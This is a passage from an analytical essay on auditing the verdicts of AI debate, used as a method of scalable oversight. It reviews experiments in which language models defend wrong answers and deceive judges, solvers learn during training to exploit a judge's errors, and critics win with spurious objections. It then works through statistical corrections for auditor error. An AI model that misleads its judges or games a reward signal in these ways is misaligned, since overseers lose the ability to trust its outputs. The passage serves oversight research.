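Two older experiments tested this protection by comparing debate with consultancy. In both, the judges answered questions about stories they had not read, and consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues had people judge arguments by skilled human debaters and by GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had both people and language models judge arguments by GPT-4-Turbo.

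| Who argued | Who judged | Wrong after consultancy | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Language models | 46% | 24% |

Adding an opponent reduced errors in three of the four comparisons. The exception was GPT-4, whose debaters seldom engaged with each other's points and often repeated quotations.

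The averages for consultancy don't show how badly a skilled liar can mislead a reader. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 deceived them only 13% of the time. Judges did better when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy. Today's models are probably better at lying.

Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges got debates wrong. There were only about 25 such debates, and each could have several causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round. Rhetoric and style had swayed the judge in only 8%. Khan and colleagues likewise found that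 the most common problem in wrongly judged debates was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater chose poor quotations.

A careful auditor would avoid some of these errors, such as overlooking a clear argument. But an auditor who reads only the transcript also lacks any evidence the honest debater left out, and may find the same false intuitions appealing. An exposed auditor should therefore have the source material as well as the transcript. That would be the story in these experiments, and the data and papers in a debate about research.

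Readers' confidence is only a partial guide to whether they were misled, so an organiser who accepts every confident audit will still accept some mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time. Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time even when they were at least 95% confident. Among the laypeople whom Carro and colleagues tested on science and technology, answers given with a post-debate confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

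### When more persuasive debaters help

Persuasion is not a fault in itself, because auditors gain from reading arguments only if arguments can change their minds. The argument about the spiralling satellite, for example, persuades a physicist because it is correct.

Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters make judges more or less accurate. To increase a debater's persuasiveness, they had it write several versions of each speech, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This second model had no access to the story or the right answer. The team then ran a tournament and gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect side, based on wins and losses, as in chess.

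Debaters won more often when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. Verdicts were therefore more accurate when two copies of a persuasive model debated each other. In consultancy, however, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve their defence of wrong ones.

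The judges in this comparison were language models, but Michael and colleagues saw a similar trend with human judges. Their judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy when skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Khan and colleagues' result depends on several conditions. One of the two answers was always correct, and the debater defending it was as capable as its opponent. The debaters could prove what was in the story, because a tool marked every quotation that matched the text. Without this tool, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was true, and judges became less accurate.

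Judges were most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story and not add any argument. The debaters' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. An organiser could try something similar by giving auditors only the quotations, data and calculations that the debaters cited. This would not remove all the persuasion, because the debaters chose the evidence, and an accurate quotation can be irrelevant.

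### When both debaters are wrong

Elasky and Nakasako dropped the condition that one answer must be correct. Two models each wrote a solution to a problem and then defended it before a weaker model, which acted as judge. Both solutions could be right, or both wrong, and the judge could accept both or reject both. The team compared debate with a form of consultancy in which each model defended its solution without responding to the other, and with a condition in which the judge saw only the solutions.

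The worst result came from a set of coding tasks with GPT-5-mini as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge.

| What the judge saw | How often it endorsed a wrong solution |
|---|---|
| Solutions only | 30% |
| Solutions and separate defences | 39% |
| Solutions and a debate | 90% |

Debate hurt the judge's accuracy mainly when both solutions were wrong. In those cases, the judge gave the right verdict 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Compared with the judge's verdicts from the solutions alone, 4.6% changed with the separate defences and 21% changed with the debate. Of the verdicts the debate changed, 76% changed for the worse.

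These figures come from one combination of models and tasks. Both solutions were correct in 82% of the coding rounds, so the judge's worst failures affected a minority of cases. But debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, about the same in four and better in one. It did better on visual logic puzzles, in a format with one solution and a critic, after the team had selected the best of four speeches.

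By contrast, debate made some judges less likely to accept wrong answers in the later experiment by Elasky and colleagues. The critic in that experiment could reject a single solution without defending another, which may have made it easier for the judge to decide that the answer was wrong. The experiment also used different models and mostly different tasks, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The judges in both experiments were language models, and human experts might be more willing to reject two confident debaters.

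When both debaters are wrong, the verdict is wrong too, but an auditor who must choose between their answers can record this only by choosing the other wrong answer. Suppose both debaters are wrong in 10 of 100 debates and the judge is right in the other 90, so the verdict error rate is 10%. An auditor who makes no mistakes in those 90 but guesses in the other 10 will agree with about five wrong verdicts and report an error rate of about 5%.

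The audit form needs a "neither" option, but that may not be enough. The GPT-5-nano judge could reject both solutions but usually failed to after a debate. This is another reason to show some blind auditors only the question, since they would agree with a wrong debater only if they reached the same wrong answer independently.

### What readers notice about style

Readers may not realise that an argument's style has influenced them. After the rewritten detective debates by Liu and colleagues, only 30% of the lay judges could say which side was biased. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). This doesn't show that spotting the bias protected them, because the researchers asked about it only after the verdict, and some judges may have rejected an argument first and called it biased later.

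Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41% when it spoke second). However, the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap could reflect which stories were easier. When debaters write their speeches simultaneously, an organiser can easily guard against an order effect by reversing the reading order for half the auditors.

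The kind of evidence judges relied on may matter more. Among judges who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The judges who focused on physical evidence may simply have read more carefully.

A debater's general skill can influence a verdict even without such tricks. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* describes simulated court cases in which AI models acted as prosecution, defence and judge. Across 20 AI judges, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most extreme contests. These figures don't measure how many verdicts were wrong. A debate between two copies of the same model largely removes the gap in skill, although one answer may still be easier to defend.

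### What happens when debaters train against a judge

Researchers call it judge hacking when a model learns during training to exploit a judge's consistent errors. Kenton and colleagues note that Jiaxin Wen and others showed training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect with small models on school mathematics problems. The solver had no opponent. A fixed judge model saw each solution without the official answer, and the solver's reward was based on the judge's estimate of the probability that the solution was correct. The table shows results for the smallest solver with three of the judges, on problems the solver had not trained on.

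| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after training | Answers correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Judge approval rose in all 11 pairings of solver and judge for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. The smallest solver didn't clearly improve even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so the judges can't be the only reason for its lack of progress. A larger solver improved by about 5 points with that reward.

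Better judges were harder to fool, but they still made elementary mistakes. The strongest judge Wang tested, the 7-billion-parameter model, accepted a solution in which the solver correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Almost any human auditor who added the numbers would have caught this error. Auditors are most useful when their weaknesses differ from the judge's, and people have different weaknesses from small language models. If debaters train against human judges instead, the errors left in their arguments will be the ones people tend to overlook, so a human auditor reading the transcript is more likely to miss them too.

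A critic can slow this process. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer. Accuracy also peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near its peak.

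This worked only after the team limited each speech to 150 words, which stopped the critic from winning by sheer length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players. However, the word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw clearly.

In a similar experiment by Wells and others, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A convincing false objection leads an auditor to reject a correct answer, so reading trained debates can increase false alarms as well as the misses caused by convincing false answers.

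Debates from early in training may be much less misleading than later ones, so an organiser should repeat the audit as training continues. Blind audits help because the speeches can't directly influence the auditors. If blind auditors start to disagree with the verdicts more often while exposed auditors do not, the debaters may have learned to mislead both the judge and the exposed auditors. The organiser would need to use questions of similar difficulty each time, since harder questions could produce the same pattern.

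### Does expertise protect the reader?

The readers in these debate experiments were laypeople, people who had not seen the source, or language models. An expert auditor has an advantage over them because he or she knows facts that neither debater mentions. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a language model judge was right 92.5% of the time with access to the full story and 75.6% of the time when it had to rely on the debate. An expert who knows the subject well enough to check the decisive claims should be closer to the judge with the full story.

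Some people also seem better than others at judging debates on subjects they know nothing about. The better half of Michael and colleagues' judges were each right in at least 90% of the debates between people. Each judged only a limited number, so some may have been lucky, but an organiser could still use debates with known answers to choose auditors who are hard to mislead.

Expertise helps less with claims the expert can't check. A physicist reading about an unpublished experiment has to rely on the debater's account, much as a layperson would. Experienced readers can also accept false claims they could have checked, as some of the paid code reviewers did with CriticGPT's invented bugs.

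An expert may also start with a mistaken belief, and a debate can strengthen it. Carro and colleagues instructed some language models to hold a false general belief about a topic, then had them judge a related debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debate to 5.6% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These changes may reflect how closely the models followed the instruction rather than how they weighed the arguments, so they are weak evidence of how a human expert with a sincere misconception would respond.

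For each claim that decides the debate, auditors should mark whether they checked it themselves or took a debater's word for it. The organiser can then tell which approvals rest on the auditor's own knowledge and which rest on the same speeches the judge believed.

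## How does the choice change the measured failure rate?

An audit produces a count of the verdicts that the auditor flagged as wrong. The share flagged is not the same as the verdict error rate, because some flags are false alarms and some wrong verdicts are not flagged. Blind auditors tend to raise more false alarms and exposed auditors probably miss more wrong verdicts, so the two kinds of audit can give very different figures for the same debates. The worse audit can even give the figure closer to the true error rate.

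### From flags to an error rate

Let *p* be the verdict error rate, *m* the miss rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. Wrong verdicts make up a share *p* of the total, and the auditor flags 1 − *m* of them. Correct verdicts make up the other 1 − *p*, and the auditor flags a share *a* of those. The share flagged is

*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose the judge gets 100 of 2,000 debates wrong, so *p* is 5%. A blind auditor misses 15% of the wrong verdicts and raises false alarms on 15% of the correct ones. An exposed auditor misses 60% of the wrong verdicts but raises false alarms on only 3% of the correct ones. These rates are invented, since nobody appears to have measured them for debate audits.

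| | Blind auditor | Exposed auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts flagged | 85 | 40 |
| Correct verdicts flagged | 285 | 57 |
| All flags | 370 (18.5%) | 97 (4.85%) |
| Wrong verdicts missed | 15 | 60 |

The exposed auditor's failure rate of 4.85% is almost exactly right, but only because its 57 false alarms nearly cancel its 60 misses. Anyone who studied the debates it flagged to learn how judges go wrong would read more sound verdicts than unsound ones. The blind auditor's figure is nearly four times the true rate, although that auditor caught more than twice as many of the real errors.

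If the judge gets worse and *p* doubles to 10%, the blind auditor flags 22% of verdicts and the exposed auditor flags 6.7%. An organiser who relied on the exposed audit would see a rise of less than two percentage points, when the error rate had actually risen by five. The share flagged equals the error rate only when false alarms and misses are equal in number, which happens at *p* = *a*/(*a* + *m*), or 4.8% for this exposed auditor and 50% for the blind one. The share flagged overstates the error rate when *p* is below that value and understates it when *p* is above it.

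Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, describes a case in which errors partly cancelled. Four language models recommended films, toys and businesses, and one of the four also checked whether each recommendation existed in a given catalogue. On 201 items that a person had also labelled, the checking model wrongly accepted 8 and wrongly rejected 16. Its overall rejection rate was therefore off by 4 percentage points, although it was wrong on 12% of the items. For toys, the rate was off by about 1 point, although the model was wrong on 22% of items. Ravikumar chose this checker because its overall rate was close to the person's, but warns that this is little evidence that it is right on any single item.

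### Correcting the count

An organiser who knows *a* and *m* can work backwards from the flags. The formula above is the same as *q* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *m*), so

*p* = (*q* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *m*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for evaluations graded by a language model. The correction gives (18.5 − 15)/70 = 5% for the blind auditor and (4.85 − 3)/37 = 5% for the exposed auditor. It also recovers the 10% for both auditors after the judge gets worse.

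The two audits would be about equally precise. If the organiser knows *a* and *m* exactly, the standard error of the corrected figure is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)/(1 − *a* − *m*), where *n* is the number of audits. With 2,000 audits, this is 1.2 percentage points for the blind auditor and 1.3 for the exposed one, compared with 0.5 for an auditor who never made a mistake. The choice between blind and exposed audits therefore depends largely on which auditor's error rates the organiser can find out.

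The next table shows how the estimate changes if the true error rate is 5% and the organiser is wrong about one of the auditor's rates.

| Rate the organiser assumes | Estimate from blind audit | Estimate from exposed audit |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate too low | 7.6% (13% instead of 15%) | 7.5% (2% instead of 3%) |
| False-alarm rate too high | 2.2% (17% instead of 15%) | 2.4% (4% instead of 3%) |
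| Miss rate too low | 4.4% (5% instead of 15%) | 2.8% (30% instead of 60%) |
| Miss rate too high | 6.4% (30% instead of 15%) | 10.9% (80% instead of 60%) |

Both audits need an accurate false-alarm rate. An organiser can measure it on the correct verdicts from questions with known answers. Most verdicts on such questions will be correct, but the measurement still takes a large sample. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had found 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because only 32 uninfected women were tested in that study. A second false positive among them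 would have lowered the estimate to about −1%.

The corrected failure rate is negative whenever the auditor flags fewer verdicts than expected from false alarms alone. This happened to Ravikumar in the film catalogue, where the person had labelled only three items as missing. Three of the four corrected rates were negative.

If the auditor flags nothing, the formula can't give a useful estimate of the failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that graded the work of customer-transaction agents and flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The corrected rate was zero or less. An organiser would have the same problem if an exposed auditor believed every wrong transcript.

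### Why the exposed miss rate is hard to know

Measuring an auditor's miss rate requires wrong verdicts, which are scarce. If an organiser runs 200 debates on questions with known answers and the judge errs on 5%, the organiser has ten wrong verdicts to show an auditor. If the auditor misses six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 31% to 83%. For an exposed audit that flags 4.85% of verdicts, the corrected error rate could then be anywhere from 2.8% to 13%, even if the false-alarm rate is known exactly. The same shortage would affect the blind auditor's estimate much less.

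An organiser could run more debates or make debaters produce extra false arguments. But a miss rate measured on one set of transcripts may not apply to another, because it depends on how persuasive the debaters are. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a grader's reliability can vary with the model it grades. Reliability here is 1 − *a* − *m*, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When the language model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its reliability was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. On mathematics answers by the same two models, the gap was smaller, 0.52 against 0.40, and could have been due to chance.

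Reusing one model's correction for another can seriously distort the results. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected figures indicated with high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate. In simulations with a weak grader whose reliability differed greatly between the two models, the shared correction did worse than no correction. The graders were language models, but a human auditor might also find one debater's false arguments easier to detect than another's.

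The same thing could happen over time as debaters train against a judge. Suppose they become more persuasive, so that the judge's error rate rises from 5% to 10% and the exposed auditor's miss rate from 60% to 80%. The auditor now flags 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 4.7% of verdicts, slightly fewer than the original 4.85%. An organiser who still used the old miss rate would report an error rate of 4.6% and conclude that the debates had improved a little.

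Better rhetoric can't change a blind auditor's miss rate, but harder questions still can, and so can debaters who start to exploit misconceptions that experts share.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, try to set a limit on misses that holds for any strategy the model might use. An average over past cases can't provide this, since a model may find a weakness that didn't appear in those cases. In one of their examples, a model says a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with a probability of at least 1/*J*, however well the model argues. A reviewer who correctly checked 20 of 40 requirements, chosen at random, would miss a lone conflict half the time.

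More checks also make it more likely that a good schedule is rejected by mistake. A reviewer who errs on 1% of checks will wrongly reject about 18% of sound schedules if each needs 20 checks. Zhang and colleagues leave the limits on both kinds of error to be set for each application, and they simulated the method only with language models. Unlike a schedule, a research claim often doesn't come with a list of things to check, so an organiser may have no such limits for the debates that matter most.

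### When judge and auditor make the same mistakes

In a debate with two candidate answers, an auditor who picks the wrong one either agrees with a wrong verdict or rejects a correct one. If the auditor's mistakes are independent of the judge's, the auditor is wrong equally often whether the judge is right or wrong, so *m* and *a* are equal. This was true of the blind auditor in the example. The exposed auditor was wrong on 3% of the debates the judge got right and 60% of those the judge got wrong. This tendency to be wrong on the same debates as the judge is called correlated error.

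The exposed auditor answers 94% of questions correctly overall, and the blind auditor 85%. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between them, because someone who copied every verdict would be right 95% of the time without ever finding an error.

Reading the transcript directly correlates the auditor's errors with the judge's, because both respond to the same speeches. Some correlation is likely to remain in a blind audit, since questions that are hard for the judge are often hard for the auditor too. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 questions are hard, and the judge gets 100 of them wrong and none of the easy ones. A blind auditor gets 35% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones wrong, which is again 15% overall. On any given hard question, neither one's answer affects the other's.

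The auditor now misses 35 of the 100 wrong verdicts instead of 15, and flags 330 debates (16.5%) instead of 370. An organiser who knows that the auditor errs 15% of the time, and assumes the rate is the same for right and wrong verdicts, would calculate an error rate of (16.5 − 15)/70 = 2.1%, although the true rate is still 5%.

With two answers, the auditor disagrees with the verdict exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If *e* is the auditor's overall error rate and *b* is the share of debates on which both are wrong, the share flagged is

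*q* = *p* + *e* − 2*b*.

For a given *p* and *e*, every additional shared mistake removes two flags, so an organiser who underestimates the overlap will make the judge look better than it is. Without an assumption about the overlap, knowing *q* and *e* narrows *p* very little. In this example, *p* could be anywhere from 1.5% to 31.5%.

Sorting the questions by difficulty would solve the problem here. Among the hard questions, the auditor flags 42.5% and has an error rate of 35%, so the correction gives (42.5 − 35)/30 = 25%, which is right. Among the easy ones, it correctly gives zero. *From Alarms to Probabilities* uses a separate correction for each group of cases in the same way, for human reviewers of possible machine faults. The reviewers had a false-alarm rate of 58% in a blind test on hard cases, while the assumed rate for groups of clear cases was 5% to 10%. With debates, an organiser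 would have to judge difficulty before seeing who was right, and some questions look easy only because everyone shares the same misconception.

Another approach is to add raters and do without an answer key. Statistical models can estimate each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree with one another. In the simplest version, there are two candidate answers, and each rater has a single error rate that doesn't depend on which answer is true. Two raters with independent errors at rates *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> disagree on a share *d* of questions, where

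1 − 2*d* = (1 − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − 2*e*<sub>2</sub>).

A judge and two auditors form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. If *d*<sub>J1</sub> and *d*<sub>J2</sub> are the judge's disagreement rates with the two auditors, and *d*<sub>12</sub> is the auditors' disagreement rate with each other, then

1 − 2*p* = √((1 − 2*d*<sub>J1</sub>)(1 − 2*d*<sub>J2</sub>)/(1 − 2*d*<sub>12</sub>)).

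This requires every rater to do better than chance and the raters' errors to be independent. The table shows what happens when the errors aren't independent. The true error rate is 5% in each row.

| Auditors | Each auditor disagrees with judge | Auditors disagree with each other | Estimated verdict error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blind, independent errors | 18.5% | 25.5% | 5.0% |
| Two blind, same questions hard for everyone | 16.5% | 23.5% | 4.0% |
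| Two exposed | 4.85% | 7.9% | 0.8% |

With blind auditors, the method can handle some overlap in which questions the judge and auditors find hard. With exposed auditors, it puts the error rate at less than a sixth of its true value, because it treats their agreement with the judge as independent confirmation. The last row even assumes that bad transcripts mislead the two exposed auditors independently of each other, which is probably too generous. With more raters, a model can allow for some kinds of shared error, but without outside evidence it can't distinguish a question that everyone gets right from one that everyone gets wrong in the same way.

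Correlated error can also distort comparisons between judges. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference caused only limited bias in the difference between two tests' accuracy, except when only one test shared the reference's errors. That exception would apply if an organiser used exposed auditors to compare a judge that reads debates with one that sees only the question. The auditors would share mistakes with the judge that reads debates, making it look better than it is.

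### What medical research has measured

Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test. They compare the test with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, that somebody usually has to interpret. The test corresponds to the judge, and the person who interprets the reference to the auditor. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that an imperfect reference makes a test look better than it is if both tend to err on the same patients, and worse if their errors are independent.

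Two biases in studies of diagnostic tests resemble those of an exposed audit. In diagnostic review bias, the person interpreting the reference standard, against which the test is judged, knows the test result and may search harder for disease after a positive one. An auditor who knows the verdict runs a similar risk. In incorporation bias, the test is part of the reference standard. For example, one study of scans for blocked brain shunts used the surgeon's decision to operate as its reference standard, but the surgeons had looked at those scans before deciding. An auditor who relies on the transcript is in a similar position, because the verdict was also based on it.

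Two large analyses estimated how much such flaws change the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. According to Pavlou and colleagues, Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies in 1999 and found odds ratios 1.3 times as high without blinding (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9). Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) analysed 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses and put the figure at 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6). They also found odds ratios 1.4 times as high (0.7 to 2.8) when the test formed part of the reference, but only 24 studies had this flaw.

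These effects are small, and they could all be zero. A test that correctly classifies 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people has an odds ratio of 16. Multiplying that by 1.3 would make the test look about 82% accurate in both groups.

In the running example, the judge's apparent odds ratio would be about 20 times as high with the exposed auditor as with the blind one. Medical research doesn't support a gap that large, but it doesn't rule one out either. A medical test result is usually a number or an image, whereas the exposed auditor reads several paragraphs that the winning debater wrote to be convincing.

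The medical averages may also understate the problem in medicine. Rutjes et al. compared different studies of the same test rather than the same readings with and without blinding, and 216 of the 487 studies didn't report whether the readers were blinded. Rutjes et al. and Pavlou et al. both point out that the odds ratio can stay the same when a bias raises a test's measured accuracy in sick people and lowers it in healthy people, or the reverse.

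A later review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013), found consistent evidence that results depend on the reference standard, differences between observers and the clinical information that readers have. It does not name knowledge of the test result among the consistent effects, and it describes the evidence for sources of bias outside its list as limited.

Guidance favours blinding, although the evidence on how much it changes results is weak. Pavlou and colleagues, whose advice follows the QUADAS-2 checklist for judging diagnostic studies, recommend hiding the test result from whoever interprets the reference standard. Under QUADAS-3, released in February 2026, reviewers describe the ideal study before they assess the risk of bias in the real one, according to the University of Bristol. For a debate audit, that would mean writing down, before anyone sees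 a transcript, what the auditor should know.

Advice for routine practice is less firm. Cooper and colleagues note that European breast screening guidelines used to recommend hiding the first reader's decision from the second, but the version current in 2021 recommended this only for research. An audit of debates is closer to research because its purpose is to measure an error rate, although an organiser may also want to correct individual verdicts.

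### Combining exposed audits with a blind panel

An organiser can combine the two kinds of audit. Exposed auditors check many debates cheaply, and a panel of experts, working blind, carefully answers the questions from a small random subset. The organiser treats the panel's answers as true and uses them to correct the exposed audits. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces this method to survey sampling in the 1970s and notes that researchers in causal inference and machine learning later developed it independently.

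Suppose the true error rate has risen to 10%, and exposed auditors flag 134 of 2,000 verdicts, or 6.7%. The panel answers 200 of the same questions. It finds 12 wrong verdicts that the exposed auditors passed and 5 correct ones that they flagged. Misses exceed false alarms by 7 in 200, or 3.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6.7 + 3.5 = 10.2%. On average over many samples, the corrected estimate equals the true error rate however bad the exposed auditors are, as long as the panel is right. The organiser also doesn't need a miss rate from older debates.

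The panel has to review a random sample of all the debates. If it reviewed only flagged verdicts, it would never find the wrong verdicts that were not flagged. Pavlou and colleagues give an example from heart scans, where doctors mainly sent patients with abnormal scans for the definitive test. The scan appeared to detect 98% of patients with disease and to clear only 13% of healthy patients. After a statistical correction for the patients who did not have the definitive test, the figures were 65% and 67%.

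Whether the exposed audits add much precision depends on how closely their flags follow the panel's. The correlation between the two is

*ρ* = (1 − *a* − *m*) √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*))).

With the original figures (*p* = 5%, *a* = 3%, *m* = 60%), the correlation *ρ* is about 0.38. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) shows that cheap labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to *ρ*², or 14% here. If the exposed auditors missed only 20% of wrong verdicts, *ρ* would be about 0.66 and the maximum reduction about 44%.

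To reach these limits, the organiser has to give the exposed flags less than full weight. The organiser starts with the panel's error rate and adjusts it according to whether the panel's sample contains a larger or smaller share of flagged debates than the whole set. The best weight for the adjustment is about 0.38 when the exposed auditors miss 60% of errors and 0.57 when they miss 20%. At full weight, as in the simple calculation above, flags from auditors who miss 60% of errors would make the estimate less precise than the panel's answers alone.

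Reaching the limits also takes a very large number of exposed audits. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) derives the actual saving for comparisons between two systems as *ρ*² × *U*/(*L* + *U*), where *L* is the number of cases with a human label and *U* the number without. The same factor applies here. With 200 panel answers and 1,800 other exposed audits, the variance falls by 12.7% in the 60% case, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 229 panel answers alone. In the 20% case, it is as precise as one from about 332.

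The mixed design is therefore worth its cost only if panel answers are much more expensive than exposed audits. With *n* panel answers and *N* exposed audits, including those on the panel's cases, the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*) × ((1 − *ρ*²)/*n* + *ρ*²/*N*).

With the best split of a fixed budget, exposed audits save money only if one panel answer costs more than about 7 audits when auditors miss 20% of errors, or about 26 when they miss 60%. When experts graded GDPval tasks, checking finished work took them 27% as long as doing it. At that ratio, an answer from a panel of five costs as much as about 19 exposed audits, so the mixed design would save roughly a fifth of the budget if auditors missed 20% of errors and nothing if they missed 60%.

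These calculations assume that the organiser knows the correlation. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when the true correlation is small, errors in estimating it can make the measured failure rate less accurate than it would be without the cheap labels. If the error rate is 5%, a panel that answers 200 questions will find only about ten wrong verdicts, which is very little data for estimating a correlation.

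A single blind expert could do the cheap audits instead. With false-alarm and miss rates of 15% each, the correlation with the panel would be 0.39 and the limit 15%, almost the same as for an exposed auditor who misses 60% of errors. The choice would then depend on which audit is cheaper, except that the exposed auditor can also report what went wrong in the debate.

The weakest assumption is that the panel is right. Suppose blind experts are each wrong 15% of the time, independently of one another and of the judge, and the panel takes a majority vote. A panel of three would be wrong on 6% of questions and would report a verdict error rate of 10.5% when the true rate was 5%. A panel of five would be wrong on 2.7% and report 7.4%. If the experts found the same questions hard, the majority would be wrong more often. A panel therefore needs additional safeguards, such as extra time, shared sources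 and a discussion after each member has recorded an answer. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) notes that random variation in the human judgements also limits how much cheap labels can save.

Even a careful panel will disagree on some questions. *Dichotomization of the reference standard* (Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2018) simulated panels of doctors who had to classify each patient as sick or healthy, and showed that forcing this decision can bias the measured accuracy of a test. If a debate panel is only 70% sure that a verdict is wrong, the organiser can enter 0.7 instead of 1 when calculating the failure rate, provided the panel's probabilities are well calibrated.

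## Is it better to solve first and read afterwards?

The second answer in a solve-first audit is better than the blind one only if reading the transcript makes the expert drop more false alarms than valid objections. Experiments with people who answered before seeing AI advice suggest this can happen, but some experts barely reconsider once they have committed to an answer.

### The procedure

1. The auditor gets the question with any data and sources, and writes down an answer, a probability that it is right, and the reasoning, marking the step they trust least.
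2. The organiser stores a copy that the auditor can't edit.
3. The organiser releases the transcript without the verdict or the judge's comments.
4. The auditor gives a second answer and probability. An auditor who switches copies out the passage that caused the change and notes whether they checked it. An auditor who doesn't switch explains what is wrong with the best argument for the other answer.
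5. The organiser reports the error rate from the first answers and from the second answers, along with the number of changes towards the verdict and away from it.

The organiser can tell from the copied passage whether an auditor switched because of a step that anyone can check, such as the satellite's spiral, or only because of a debater's word. If several auditors switch at the same passage, a panel can check it once for all of them.

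On tasks that take days, the organiser could limit the time for the first stage. The auditor would then record a rough probability and the approach they would have taken. These would still show what the auditor thought before anyone tried to persuade them.

### Radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) compared two orders of work among 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the output. The answer key was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image earlier. The researchers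 favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

| | AI output shown at once | AI output shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Found the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

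The two accuracy rows cover only the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the answer key is most reliable. Radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Across all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate (90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others), and the AI alone was 94% accurate.

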